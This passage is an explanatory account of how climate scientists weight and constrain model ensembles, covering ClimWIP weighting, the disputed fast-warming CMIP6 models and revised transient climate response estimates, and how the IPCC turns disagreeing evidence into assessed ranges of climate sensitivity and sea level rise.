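The 17 projections did reasonably well because global temperature depends mostly on how much extra heat greenhouse gases trap and how much more escapes as the planet warms. That is close to Lloyd's causal core, and it is a reason to trust the models on global warming regardless of how many there are. The record is not a success for agreement, since the projections did not all give the same warming and several of the early ones came from simple models with no grid of cells or map of clouds.

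### Wrong together in the tropical Pacific

Climate models have largely agreed on the pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific, but that pattern doesn't match observations. Since about 1980, the western tropical Pacific has warmed strongly while parts of the eastern equatorial Pacific have cooled slightly, so the temperature difference between them has grown. Most models simulate the opposite, with extra warming in the east.

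Natural fluctuations in the Pacific that can last for decades could explain some of this. *Systematic Climate Model Biases in the Large-Scale Patterns of Recent Sea-Surface Temperature and Sea-Level Pressure Change* (Wills, Dong and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 16 models, each run many times. It found differences between observed and simulated trends from 1979 to 2020 that had less than a 5% probability of arising from natural fluctuations of the size the models produce. This makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models' response to greenhouse gases is wrong, because the models might underestimate natural fluctuations.

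*Strengthening tropical Pacific zonal sea surface temperature gradient consistent with rising greenhouse gases* (Seager, Cane and colleagues, 2019) proposed a specific error that the models share. In the Pacific, cold water wells up along the equator in the east and forms a long cool tongue. Models make this tongue too cold, and Seager and colleagues argued that this makes them warm it too much when greenhouse gases increase. In a simpler model without that error, rising greenhouse gases strengthened the temperature contrast between west and east, as observed. Other scientists give more weight to natural variability or to influences that the models leave out, such as meltwater from Antarctica.

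If Seager and colleagues are right, the argument from robustness fails in this case. Nearly all the models agree because, although they differ in many assumptions, they don't differ enough in the one that produces the result.

The error also affects other projections. When the west warms more than the east, more low cloud forms over the eastern Pacific and reflects sunlight, which slows global warming. If the east begins to catch up, some of that cloud will probably disappear and warming could speed up. The temperature pattern also affects rainfall far from the tropics. A cool eastern Pacific, as in La Niña years, tends to bring dry winters to the American Southwest, so the 18 models that projected drying there could have the direction right but the amount wrong.

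## Weighting models, and the dispute over models that warm too fast

Most charts of CMIP results give every model the same weight. Climate scientists call this practice "model democracy", and it appeals partly because nobody can accuse the analyst of favouring particular models.

Reto Knutti, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, asked in a 2010 essay whether "model democracy", the practice of giving every model equal weight, should end. Equal weights make sense if the models are about equally good and independent of one another, but they are neither. A centre that submits three versions of its model has three times the influence of a centre that submits one, and a model that puts the monsoon in the wrong place counts as much as one that gets it right. Abramowitz and colleagues, including Knutti, later warned that equal weighting will probably bias the results if the ensemble contains near-copies.

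Replacing equal weights is harder than criticising them, because the analyst has to say what makes a model good. The aim is an accurate projection for 2090, but the analyst can only check how well a model simulates the past and present.

### A weight for skill and independence

One well-known method, which Knutti's group helped to develop, is ClimWIP (climate model weighting by independence and performance). The weight of model $i$ is

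$$w_i = \frac{e^{-(D_i/\sigma_D)^2}}{1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{-(S_{ij}/\sigma_S)^2}}$$

$D_i$ is the model's distance from observations, such as the typical difference between its surface temperature map and the observed one. $S_{ij}$ is the same kind of distance between models $i$ and $j$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how large a distance must be to matter much. The analyst then divides each weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

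The numerator is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, and it shrinks quickly as the model's distance from them grows. The denominator is 1 for a model unlike any other and rises by nearly 1 for every close copy.

Suppose models A and B are duplicates and model C is very different. The distance between A and B is zero, so the bottom of the fraction is 2 for each of them and 1 for C. If all three match the observations equally well, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and the duplicates together count as much as C. Now suppose A and B are closer to the observations, with $D/\sigma_D$ of 0.5 against 1 for C. The top of the fraction is then 0.78 for A and B and 0.37 for C. Dividing by the bottom gives 0.39 for each duplicate and leaves C at 0.37, so the rescaled weights are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32.

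If A and B project 3°C of warming and C projects 4°C, the weighted averages are:

| Method | A | B | C | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model democracy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.33°C |
| ClimWIP, equal skill | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.50°C |
| ClimWIP, A and B more accurate | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 3.32°C |
| The same, with $\sigma_D$ halved | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 3.05°C |
| The same, with $\sigma_D$ doubled | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 3.45°C |

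In the third row, the credit for accuracy almost exactly cancels the penalty for duplication, so the result is nearly the same as under model democracy. The last two rows use the same models and observations as the third and change only $\sigma_D$, yet C's share goes from 5% to 45%.

The analyst also has to choose which variables to score. ClimWIP lowers the weight of two models that resemble each other, even if they are similar because both are accurate.

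Abramowitz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Nadja Herger and others, which found that choosing models on performance alone, without considering their independence, could produce a less accurate ensemble average than choosing them at random.

The formula given earlier for the error of an average, $s\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/n}$, shows how this can happen. Suppose five models picked at random each have a typical error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Their average has a typical error of 0.66. Now suppose the five top scorers each have a typical error of 0.9, but several belong to the same family, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Their average has a typical error of 0.74.

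### Testing a method on a model's future

A perfect-model test lets an analyst evaluate a weighting method without waiting decades for observations. The analyst treats one model's simulation as reality and weights the other models by how well they match its simulated past, which stands in for the observations. The analyst then uses the weighted models to forecast the chosen model's future. Because that simulated future is already in the archive, the analyst can check whether the forecast is more accurate than a plain average, then repeat the exercise with the next model.

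Perfect-model tests can also help choose $\sigma_D$. If it is too small, one or two models get nearly all the weight, the forecast range becomes too narrow, and the future simulated by the model treated as the truth falls outside that range too often.

If the ensemble contains a near-copy of the chosen model, the copy will match both that model's past and future, and the test will overstate the method's accuracy. The real climate has no near-copy in the ensemble, so the analyst should remove the chosen model's close relatives as well.

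There is little reason to use a method that fails this test. Models resemble one another more than they resemble the Earth, so a method that can't predict a model's future is unlikely to predict the Earth's. But a method can pass and still be wrong about the Earth, because models share errors. If nearly all models make the eastern equatorial Pacific too cold, the model standing in for reality probably does too, and the test then can't show how that error distorts the method's predictions for the Earth.

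Collections of emissions scenarios have a similar duplication problem. If one research team contributes fifty variants of a pathway and another contributes one, the first team largely determines the median. An analyst could correct for this with something like the denominator of the ClimWIP formula. The numerator has no good equivalent, because many scenarios describe what it would take to meet a climate target, and such a scenario isn't flawed if actual emissions turn out differently.

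### The fast-warming models of CMIP6

Weighting became a practical problem for the IPCC with CMIP6, because some of the new models were very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that the models' transient climate response (TCR) covers a wider range than in CMIP5, and that more models lie above the IPCC's assessed range than below it. In a middle scenario roughly in line with current policies, several models pass 3°C of warming by mid-century.

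The models with a high TCR also tended to simulate more warming after 1975 than the world has actually seen. Scientists used this to judge them, with a method based on the simple formula for warming given earlier, $\Delta T \approx F/(\kappa-\lambda)$. If $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, the same formula gives $\text{TCR} \approx F_{2\times}/(\kappa-\lambda)$. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown denominator:

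$$\text{TCR} \approx \frac{F_{2\times}}{F}\,\Delta T$$

So if the forcing over some period is half of what a doubling of CO2 would produce, TCR should be about twice the warming over that period. Analysts also plot each model's TCR against its simulated warming in recent decades, fit a straight line, and read off the TCR that corresponds to the observed warming. They call this an emergent constraint because the relationship appears only across an ensemble of models.

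Two analyses of this kind in 2020 put TCR at about 1.6 and 1.7°C, and both found the fastest-warming models hard to reconcile with the temperature record. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (2020), which Knutti co-authored, reported that weighting the models also lowered the projections.

The IPCC followed this evidence in its sixth assessment, in 2021. It combined the simulations with observed warming and with an assessment of climate sensitivity that also used other evidence, whereas its fifth assessment had taken the range of future warming directly from the models. Its best estimate of TCR was 1.8°C, with a 90% confidence range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Models with a TCR above 2.4°C stayed in the archive, but the IPCC's main temperature projections were lower than a plain average of all the models.

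That didn't help researchers who downloaded the CMIP6 data to study crops or floods and averaged all the models. In 2022 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged them, in the journal *Nature*, to stop doing this and suggested comparing models at a given amount of warming instead of in a given year. If one model reaches 2°C in 2040 and another in 2055, a researcher can compare their rainfall in those two years, and how fast each model warmed hardly matters. This works well for studying what a world 2°C warmer would be like, but a city can't use it to work out when to expect that warming.

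McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu examined whether discounting the fast-warming models also helps with rainfall and regional change. It can help only to the extent that those changes depend on global warming. If a local change has a correlation of $r$ with global warming across the models, knowing the exact amount of global warming would still leave a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the local spread. A correlation of 0.9, typical of a variable that closely follows global temperature, would leave 44% of the spread. A correlation of 0.3, more like that of rainfall where models disagree about the path of storms, would leave 95%. In that second case, removing the fast-warming models could do harm, because some of them might simulate the storms best.

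Some fast-warming models did well on other evidence. SciTechDaily's *Could Climate Change Be Worse Than We Thought?* describes how Lucile Ricard and Athanasios Nenes at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, rated the models on how well they reproduce sea surface temperatures. About a third did poorly, another third did well and were not especially sensitive to carbon emissions, and the last third did well and were highly sensitive. Nenes concluded that the sensitive models "are plausible and should be taken seriously." The rating supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that a high sensitivity is likely, because a good match with present temperatures was a poor guide to future warming in CMIP3.

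### Correcting the temperature record

Scoring models by past warming works only if the observed warming is close to the forced response. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues argued in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* (2026) that natural fluctuations had made the observed warming smaller than the forced response. Knutti is one of the four authors, so he has worked on both the weighting that lowered the projections and the re-scoring that raised them. The paper came out as a preprint in March and in *Earth's Future* in August.

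To measure the fluctuations, Gyuleva and colleagues used initial-condition ensembles and counted each run's departure from its model's average as internal variability. They trained a statistical model to predict each year's departure using that year's map of surface temperatures. A cold eastern Pacific, for example, usually goes with a cooler year for the whole planet. They then gave the statistical model the observed maps from 1940 to 2024 and subtracted its estimates from the observed record.

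Internal variability suppressed warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier analysts used to score the models. That period includes the slowdown in surface warming of the 2000s. Correcting for this variability raises the warming trend for those years by 0.026°C per decade and the estimate of TCR by 0.21°C. Gyuleva called the choice of period "really bad luck" (quoted in Aris 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more*).

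With data up to 2024, the correction matters less, raising the estimate of TCR by only 0.1°C, from 1.7 to 1.8°C, which is the IPCC's best estimate. For analyses that stopped in 2014, the low figures from 2020 do look too low, by about 0.3°C according to Gyuleva and colleagues. But the correction alone doesn't justify an estimate above the IPCC's.

### Scoring models by the planet's energy

Most of the increase comes from a second kind of evidence. Since 2001, satellites have measured how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it sends back to space. The difference is the energy imbalance, $N$ in the earlier formula.

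Trends in the total imbalance are fairly similar across the models, perhaps because many centres tune their models to it. Trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat differ much more. In a model that warms fast, melting ice and changing clouds make the planet absorb much more sunlight, but the warmer planet also emits much more heat. Suppose that each decade, absorbed sunlight rises by 1 watt per square metre and emitted heat by 0.6 in one model, while in another they rise by 0.4 and 0. The imbalance grows by 0.4 in both, so we need the separate trends to tell which model is more sensitive.

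Gyuleva and colleagues combined the two trends into one number for each model and used it in an emergent constraint. They gave each family of models equal weight when fitting the line, though this hardly changed the results. They limited the analysis to models with at least five runs, to reduce the noise from internal variability. The estimates of TCR differ considerably:

| Evidence | Best estimate | Top of the 90% range |
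|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1981–2024, uncorrected | 1.7°C | 2.2°C |
| Temperature, 1981–2024, corrected for variability | 1.8°C | 2.3°C |
| Temperature, 2001–2024, corrected for variability | 2.0°C | 2.6°C |
| Energy trends, 2001–2024, uncorrected | 2.4°C | 3.0°C |

Correcting the energy trends for variability makes almost no difference to the best estimate.

To reach a single range, Gyuleva and colleagues assumed that the better models are those that match both kinds of observation, and looked for where the estimates overlapped. This put the bottom of the range at 1.9°C. For the top, they considered 2.3°C, from the longer temperature record, and called it the statistically conservative choice. They settled on 2.6°C, from the shorter record, because they saw some evidence that the real climate had begun to behave more like the faster-warming models and because they could not rule out the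 higher figure.

The preprint gives the range of 1.9 to 2.6°C but no best estimate. The best estimate reported in August, 2.25°C, is the midpoint of that range. If Gyuleva and colleagues had chosen the conservative upper limit, the midpoint would have been 2.1°C. So about a third of the increase from the IPCC's 1.8°C depends on which temperature record sets the upper limit.

Aris overstates the result when he says the discarded models were right. Gyuleva and colleagues make the much weaker claim that it has become "increasingly difficult to exclude high sensitivity models entirely." CMIP6 models have TCRs of up to 3°C, so the fastest-warming ones are still outside the new range.

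Aris also reports that the world is heading for 3.25°C of warming by 2100 instead of 2.6°C. This adds 25% to the whole 2.6°C, because the new TCR estimate of 2.25°C is 25% higher than 1.8°C. But roughly 1.4°C of that warming has already happened, and the new estimate can't change it. Adding 25% to the remaining 1.2°C gives a total of about 2.9°C, which is still a serious increase if the new estimate is right.

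### Reasons for doubt

Other scientists received the study well but had reservations about the energy trends. Drew Shindell of Duke University told reporters that removing natural variability was a valuable step, but he was not yet convinced that the radiation measurements are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva appears to share some of this concern. *Switzerland's worst-case climate scenario now more likely, say scientists* (Brandt, 2026) reports that she described the energy imbalance as both the main reason for the upward revision and the weakest part of the research.

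One weakness is the scatter around the fitted line. Across the models, TCR has a correlation of 0.73 with the energy trends and 0.87 with the warming since 1981. Squaring these correlations shows that the energy trends account for about half of the variation in TCR, and past warming for about three quarters. More years of satellite data won't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the models and little from internal variability. Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales called the conclusion plausible and the approach reasonable, but said that doing better would require better climate models.

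Before Gyuleva and colleagues corrected for variability, no model matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the energy trends since 2001. When they made the correction and used 2001–2024 for both, one family of models did. This is a problem for a method that estimates the Earth's TCR from a line fitted to models, because the line may not apply to the Earth if almost none of the models behaves like it in both respects.

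The shorter temperature record has its own problem, because it ends with the exceptional heat and strong El Niño of 2023 and 2024. Using a perfect-model test, Gyuleva and colleagues found that chance could explain why the estimate rose from 1.8 to 2.0°C when they dropped the years before 2001. In their conference summary, they describe estimates from short, recent trends as "much more uncertain."

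They also acknowledge two possible errors that their tests could miss. The models used a scenario for the years after 2014, and pollution may have fallen in different places than the scenario assumed. The CMIP7 inputs should help check this. The models may also share a bias, most likely in the pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues argue in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming* that this pattern has biased estimates of sensitivity based on past warming. That is a reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't justify returning to the lower estimates, since a pattern that slowed past warming would have made those estimates too low.

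Gyuleva herself said that the results need confirmation from other sources. Two studies published in June 2026 bear on this, and neither settles it.

Boardman and colleagues repeated one of the 2020 analyses with 31 models and temperatures up to 2024. They compared the average for 1975–1985 with the average for 2014–2024, which smooths out single hot years, and estimated TCR at 1.81°C with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Adding data from 2020 to 2024 raised the best estimate by less than 0.05°C. Switching to an improved set of temperature measurements had a larger effect. They concluded that the record heat of 2023 and 2024 does not justify raising the likely ranges.

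Sherwood had expected the steep recent warming to raise estimated ranges whatever the method, but in this analysis it barely did. Unlike Gyuleva and colleagues, Boardman and colleagues did not remove slow natural fluctuations. When they assumed they had underestimated internal variability by a factor of 2.7, the range widened only to 1.18–2.42°C. However, that check allows for more noise in both directions, so it doesn't address the claim about the Pacific, which is that the noise went mostly one way.

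In *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude*, Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen (2026) used the same satellite programme but looked at the average size of the imbalance from 2001 to 2025. Some models gain or lose energy even when nothing outside them changes, so Bimpiri and colleagues first subtracted each model's imbalance in its pre-industrial control run. After this correction, 13 of the 30 models agreed with the observed size, and models with an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) of 3 to 5°C matched it best. Most models underestimated how fast the imbalance has grown.

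Bimpiri and colleagues call these sensitivities moderate, but the lowest of them is the IPCC's best estimate. With their values for ocean heat uptake, the simple formulas for sensitivity give a TCR of about 1.8 to 2.3°C for an ECS of 3 to 5°C. That supports Gyuleva's case against low sensitivities more than it supports a TCR as high as 2.6°C.

The long temperature record still implies a TCR of about 1.8°C, with or without a correction for variability. The energy measurements imply a higher value, but scientists don't yet agree on how far to trust them. Replacing the IPCC's best estimate with 2.25°C would be premature, but there is now less reason to be confident that TCR is below 2.4°C.

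### Lowering a model's weight without discarding it

The IPCC had good reasons in 2021 to discount the fast-warming models. Several analyses agreed, and there was a simple physical argument for testing models against past warming. But the analyses were not independent, because they used much the same few decades of temperatures, and one run of cool years in the Pacific could skew them all.

Scores of this kind can also change a lot after a small correction. In the ClimWIP formula, a model whose distance from the observations is $2\sigma_D$ has a weight with a numerator of 0.018. If a corrected record reduces the distance to $1.5\sigma_D$, the numerator rises to 0.105, almost six times as large. An analyst who kept the model can recalculate the weights, but one who dropped it and built a flood study on the remaining models has to find the missing simulations and rerun the whole study.

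Gyuleva and colleagues could score the models against 24 years of satellite data because CMIP's archive had kept the simulations that looked too warm in 2020. The discounted models also remained useful for other purposes. An engineer designing a dam may want to know what would happen with a TCR of 2.5°C, even if that is unlikely, and a model with that sensitivity can help answer the question whatever its weight in a best estimate.

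This does not justify going back to equal weights. If TCR is near 1.8°C, a study of crop losses that averages in every fast-warming model will exaggerate the losses expected in a given year, and governments may spend money in the wrong places. Keeping a model available does little harm by comparison, and nobody has to believe it.

Discarding models for warming too fast could also affect how centres build the next ones. A centre that expects users to reject such a model has a reason to tune its own to match the observed warming. Gyuleva and colleagues warn that an observation can no longer constrain models once modellers have tuned to it. If every centre tuned its model this way, the ensemble's projections would look more certain, and scientists could no longer use past warming to tell a good model from one that matched it only because two errors cancelled out.

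## How the IPCC turns disagreeing models into an agreed assessment

Climate scientists still disagree about the transient climate response, even when they use the same CMIP6 models. A government planning sea walls can't settle that dispute itself, so the IPCC settles it on governments' behalf. Scientists write the assessment, and governments approve the summary.

### From an outline to a reviewed report

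At the start of an assessment, governments approve the outline of chapters, nominate authors and elect the scientists who lead each working group. Those scientists choose the authors, according to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. In August 2025 they chose 664 authors for the seventh assessment. Authors are unpaid and keep their ordinary jobs.

Each chapter team writes a first draft for other experts to review, then a second for experts and governments. Governments also comment on the final draft of the summary. An older version of the IPCC procedures sets expert review at eight weeks normally and at least six. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can take part. The physical science report in the sixth assessment had 234 authors, who received 78,007 comments and had to answer each one in writing. The IPCC published the comments and answers.

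Every chapter also has review editors, senior scientists who check that the authors have dealt with the comments but do not write the text themselves. The IPCC makes them responsible for ensuring that "genuine controversies are reflected adequately in the text", so authors are supposed to report a disagreement they cannot resolve.

The authors may assess only work that others can read and check. Most of it comes from journals, but the rules also allow reports from governments and other organisations if the authors vet them. In 2007 the vetting failed, and the report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report and had no scientific basis. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010. After an outside review of its methods, it revised its procedures for expert review and for the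 sessions at which governments approve summaries (IPCC, 2011).

### What governments can and cannot change

At the end, the governments of a working group meet for a week or two. They *accept* the chapters, which run to thousands of pages. By the IPCC's definition, accepted material "has not been subject to line by line discussion and agreement". They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers, typically a few dozen pages, line by line. A sentence appears on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the chapters support the new wording.

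Governments can therefore shorten a sentence, change its emphasis, delete it or ask for a clearer one. They can't add a finding that isn't in the chapters, and the authors can refuse wording that misstates the science. Approval needs consensus, although the rules let a government that still disagrees have its view recorded.

Governments can strongly influence an IPCC summary by deleting material from it. In 2014, they removed figures from the summary on cutting emissions. The figures grouped countries by income and showed how much each group's emissions had grown. Some delegates feared that other countries would use the groupings against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the underlying report, where far fewer people would see them.

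The chapters can also change after governments approve the summary, but only to make them consistent with it. This rule looks suspicious to outsiders. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused Ben Santer, who had led the chapter on human influence, of deleting expressions of doubt after governments had accepted the text. Santer replied that he had revised the chapter in response to review comments, as the procedure required. The IPCC now publishes the drafts and comments, which makes such a charge easier to check.

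### Confidence and likelihood

Authors in different fields use words like "probable" differently, so the IPCC gives them a common vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current version in a guidance note.

Confidence is a judgement about how well founded a finding is, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence, which authors rate as limited, medium or robust, and on agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high. Robust evidence and high agreement give very high confidence. The guidance has no formula for these ratings, so authors have to decide for themselves how much thirty related models add to the evidence.

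Likelihood is a probability, and authors use it when they can put numbers on a finding:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

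The IPCC calls a range "likely" when it judges that the range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. Up to a third of such ranges could therefore miss the true value without anyone having made a mistake. Many readers interpret these terms differently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the IPCC*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the 2007 report, and the volunteers' estimates for "very likely" were typically well below the IPCC's 90% threshold.

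The IPCC's fifth assessment, in 2013, based its likely range of warming on the spread of the CMIP5 models. Under the highest-emissions scenario, the middle 90% of the models warmed by 2.6 to 4.8°C by the late twenty-first century. The assessment kept those figures but lowered the probability from 90% to at least 66%, which the IPCC calls "likely", because the models might share errors or leave out processes.

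In a bell curve, the middle 90% extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the average, and the middle 66% extends 0.95. Keeping the range but reading it as 66% therefore multiplies the standard deviation by 1.64/0.95, or about 1.7. That factor follows from the authors' judgment that 90% was too confident and "likely" was defensible, not from a separate calculation.

### Forty years of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees

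Estimates of equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) depended on judgement before the IPCC existed. In July 1979, nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, to advise the US government on carbon dioxide. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, relied on models from only two groups, led by Syukuro Manabe and James Hansen. Manabe's models gave about 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and Hansen's gave nearly 4°C. According to Manabe's later account, Charney took half a degree as a reasonable margin of error, subtracted it from the lower figure and added it to the higher one.

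The range is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the group also checked the physics behind the models, such as how much extra water vapour warmer air holds. They looked for a neglected process that could reduce the warming to almost nothing, but found none. They gave an estimate of 3°C with a "probable error" of 1.5°C. Strictly, a probable error marks a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, but they probably did not mean anything so exact.

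| Assessment | Range of ECS | Best estimate | Probability attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Near 3°C | "Probable error" |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C | Likely |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None | Likely |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C | Likely |

Van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues (1998) argued in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* that the range had survived partly because it was useful. Scientists and officials had both come to rely on it, and a new range would have needed explaining. Its meaning kept changing, from the spread of a few models to a judgement about the real climate, while the figures stayed the same. That is a fair description of the early assessments, although a range can also stay the same because the evidence hasn't improved much.

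In 2013, calculations from observed warming pointed to a climate sensitivity of about 2°C, while most models gave higher values. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report lowered the bottom of its range back to 1.5°C and gave no best estimate, explaining that the lines of evidence did not agree. This answer was honest but hard for governments to use.

### Combining three lines of evidence

Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) resolved much of that conflict in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. Instead of starting from the sensitivities of the CMIP models, its 25 authors estimated the feedback parameter $\lambda$ in three ways. They then used the formula given earlier, $\text{ECS} \approx -F/\lambda$, with a forcing of 4 watts per square metre for doubled carbon dioxide. Strictly, their figures are for a quantity closely related to ECS that leaves out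 some very slow changes.

The first line of evidence is the physics of individual processes. Sherwood and colleagues estimated each feedback from theory, observations, detailed simulations of small areas and climate models, and added them up:

| Process | Effect on $\lambda$ (watts per square metre per degree) |
|---|---|
| A warmer surface and atmosphere emit more heat | −3.20 |
| More water vapour, and a changed temperature profile | +1.15 |
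| Less snow and ice | +0.30 |
| Changes in clouds | +0.45 |
| Total | −1.30 |

Dividing 4 by 1.3 gives 3.1°C. The standard deviation of the total is 0.44, and most of that comes from clouds.

The second line is the warming since the nineteenth century. Rearranging the energy balance $N \approx F + \lambda\Delta T$ gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{N-F}{\Delta T}$$

In round numbers, the world has warmed by 1°C and is gaining 0.6 watts per square metre. If the forcing has been 1.8 watts per square metre, $\lambda$ is −1.2 and ECS is 3.3°C. But the forcing is uncertain, because pollution has cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. A forcing of 2.4 would give an ECS of 2.2°C, while a forcing of 1.2 would give 6.7°C. Past warming is therefore good evidence against a very low sensitivity but poor evidence against a high one. Sherwood and colleagues also allowed for the warming pattern in the tropical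 Pacific, which has held temperatures down. Earlier calculations had mostly ignored this pattern, which explains much of the disagreement in 2013.

The third line of evidence is the distant past, where ice ages help limit the top of the range. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, ice sheets and low carbon dioxide reduced the forcing by roughly 8 watts per square metre. For that reduction, the simple formula gives a world 6°C colder than before industrialisation if ECS is 3°C, and 12°C colder if ECS is 6°C. Fossils and ice cores suggest the cooling was about 5°C, give or take a degree or two.

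To combine the three lines, Sherwood and colleagues used Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\lambda \mid E_1,E_2,E_3) \propto p(\lambda)\,L_1(\lambda)\,L_2(\lambda)\,L_3(\lambda)$$

Here $p(\lambda)$ is how plausible each value seemed beforehand, and each $L$ is how well that value explains one line of evidence $E$. A value has to explain all three lines of evidence reasonably well to remain plausible.

Multiplying the likelihoods gives a narrower range than any single line of evidence. The process evidence alone gives a 66% range of about 2.3 to 4.5°C, which is close to Charney's. If a second, independent line gave the same value of $\lambda$ with the same error, the standard deviation would fall from 0.44 to 0.31 and the range would shrink to about 2.5 to 4°C. Sherwood and colleagues obtained 2.6 to 3.9°C from their actual evidence.

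As with models, this approach depends on the lines of evidence being independent. Measurements of ancient plankton shells and satellite measurements of clouds are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason, so these lines are much more independent than thirty models with common ancestors. But they are not completely independent, because climate models help to estimate several of the feedbacks and the correction for the Pacific. When Sherwood and colleagues changed such assumptions, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C.

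Their range also depends on their starting assumptions. They treated equal steps in $\lambda$ as equally plausible. Someone who treats equal steps in ECS that way gives 5 to 6°C as much initial weight as 2 to 3°C, and ends up with a higher range. *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (Lewis, 2022) used the same framework with different statistics and many revised inputs, and got a 66% range of only 1.75 to 2.7°C. That result is an outlier, and the satellite evidence published since fits it badly. Still, it shows that a range that looks like the output of a calculation also depends on many judgements.

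### How the sixth assessment reached 2.5 to 4 degrees

The sixth assessment used the same three kinds of evidence and added emergent constraints. It did not count the models' climate sensitivities as evidence about the real value. Those sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C in CMIP6, and the assessment had already discounted the fastest-warming models in its temperature projections. It still used models to understand particular processes.

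Process understanding alone gave a likely range of 2.5 to 5.1°C. The other lines of evidence made the upper part of that range less plausible. The authors weighed all the evidence together, including Sherwood and colleagues' calculation, and settled on 2.5 to 4°C. In their summary, they expressed high confidence in that range and in the 2°C lower limit of the wider "very likely" range, but only medium confidence in the 5°C upper limit, because the evidence against very high values was weaker.

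Four people who helped write the sixth assessment's chapter on sensitivity had also worked on the 2020 paper. Such overlap would be hard to avoid in a small field, and the chapter went through open review. But treating the paper and the IPCC's range as separate confirmations means counting many of the same judgements twice.

### What a consensus leaves out

Suppose nine ice-sheet specialists each see a 1% chance that the sea will rise by more than 1.5 metres this century, and a tenth sees a 20% chance. Their average estimate is nearly 3%, almost three times what most of them believe. A report that gives only the likely range, which all ten can accept, would omit both the disagreement and the higher average.

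*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) makes this complaint, using the IPCC's 2007 report as its example. The report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The models behind that range could not simulate how glaciers speed up when the floating ice in front of them breaks away, which scientists had recently observed in Antarctica. The IPCC authors could not agree on how to estimate the effect, so they left rapid changes in ice flow out of the range. They said so in the text and warned that larger values were possible. But the 2001 report had given a maximum of 88 cm, so anyone who compared only the numbers could think the danger had receded.

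Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted that consensus had helped establish that humans were warming the planet. They thought governments now needed to hear about the extreme possibilities too, and that IPCC authors should use other methods, such as structured surveys of experts, where models fall short.

*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, 2013) went further and argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and a dramatic claim that turns out wrong hurts them more than a cautious one does. One of the paper's examples is again sea level, which rose by about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the 2001 report's central projections implied less than 2 mm a year.

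The evidence for a general bias is mixed. Fourteen years is a short record, and the 17 old temperature projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked show no consistent underestimate once the forcing is corrected. Brysse and colleagues themselves mention some cases of overprediction, and heavy use of RCP8.5 in damage studies made many results more dramatic. Temperature and sea level differ because a process missing from a temperature model could make warming either faster or slower, whereas the missing ice processes could mostly only add to sea level. Leaving out processes that nobody can quantify is therefore a much more serious error for ice sheets than for global temperature.

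### Storylines for the extremes

In the sixth assessment, the authors responded by describing low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in separate storylines. A storyline sets out step by step how an extreme outcome could happen, without requiring the authors to agree on its probability. In the sea level storyline, ice shelves around Antarctica break up earlier than expected, the glaciers behind them become unstable, and Greenland melts faster than projected.

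With very high emissions, the likely range of sea level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. The summary adds that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", and its sea level chart includes a dashed line for this case. Governments approved both the wording and the line. For temperature, the report similarly used simulations that warm unusually fast to show what the world would look like if climate sensitivity were near the top of the very likely range.

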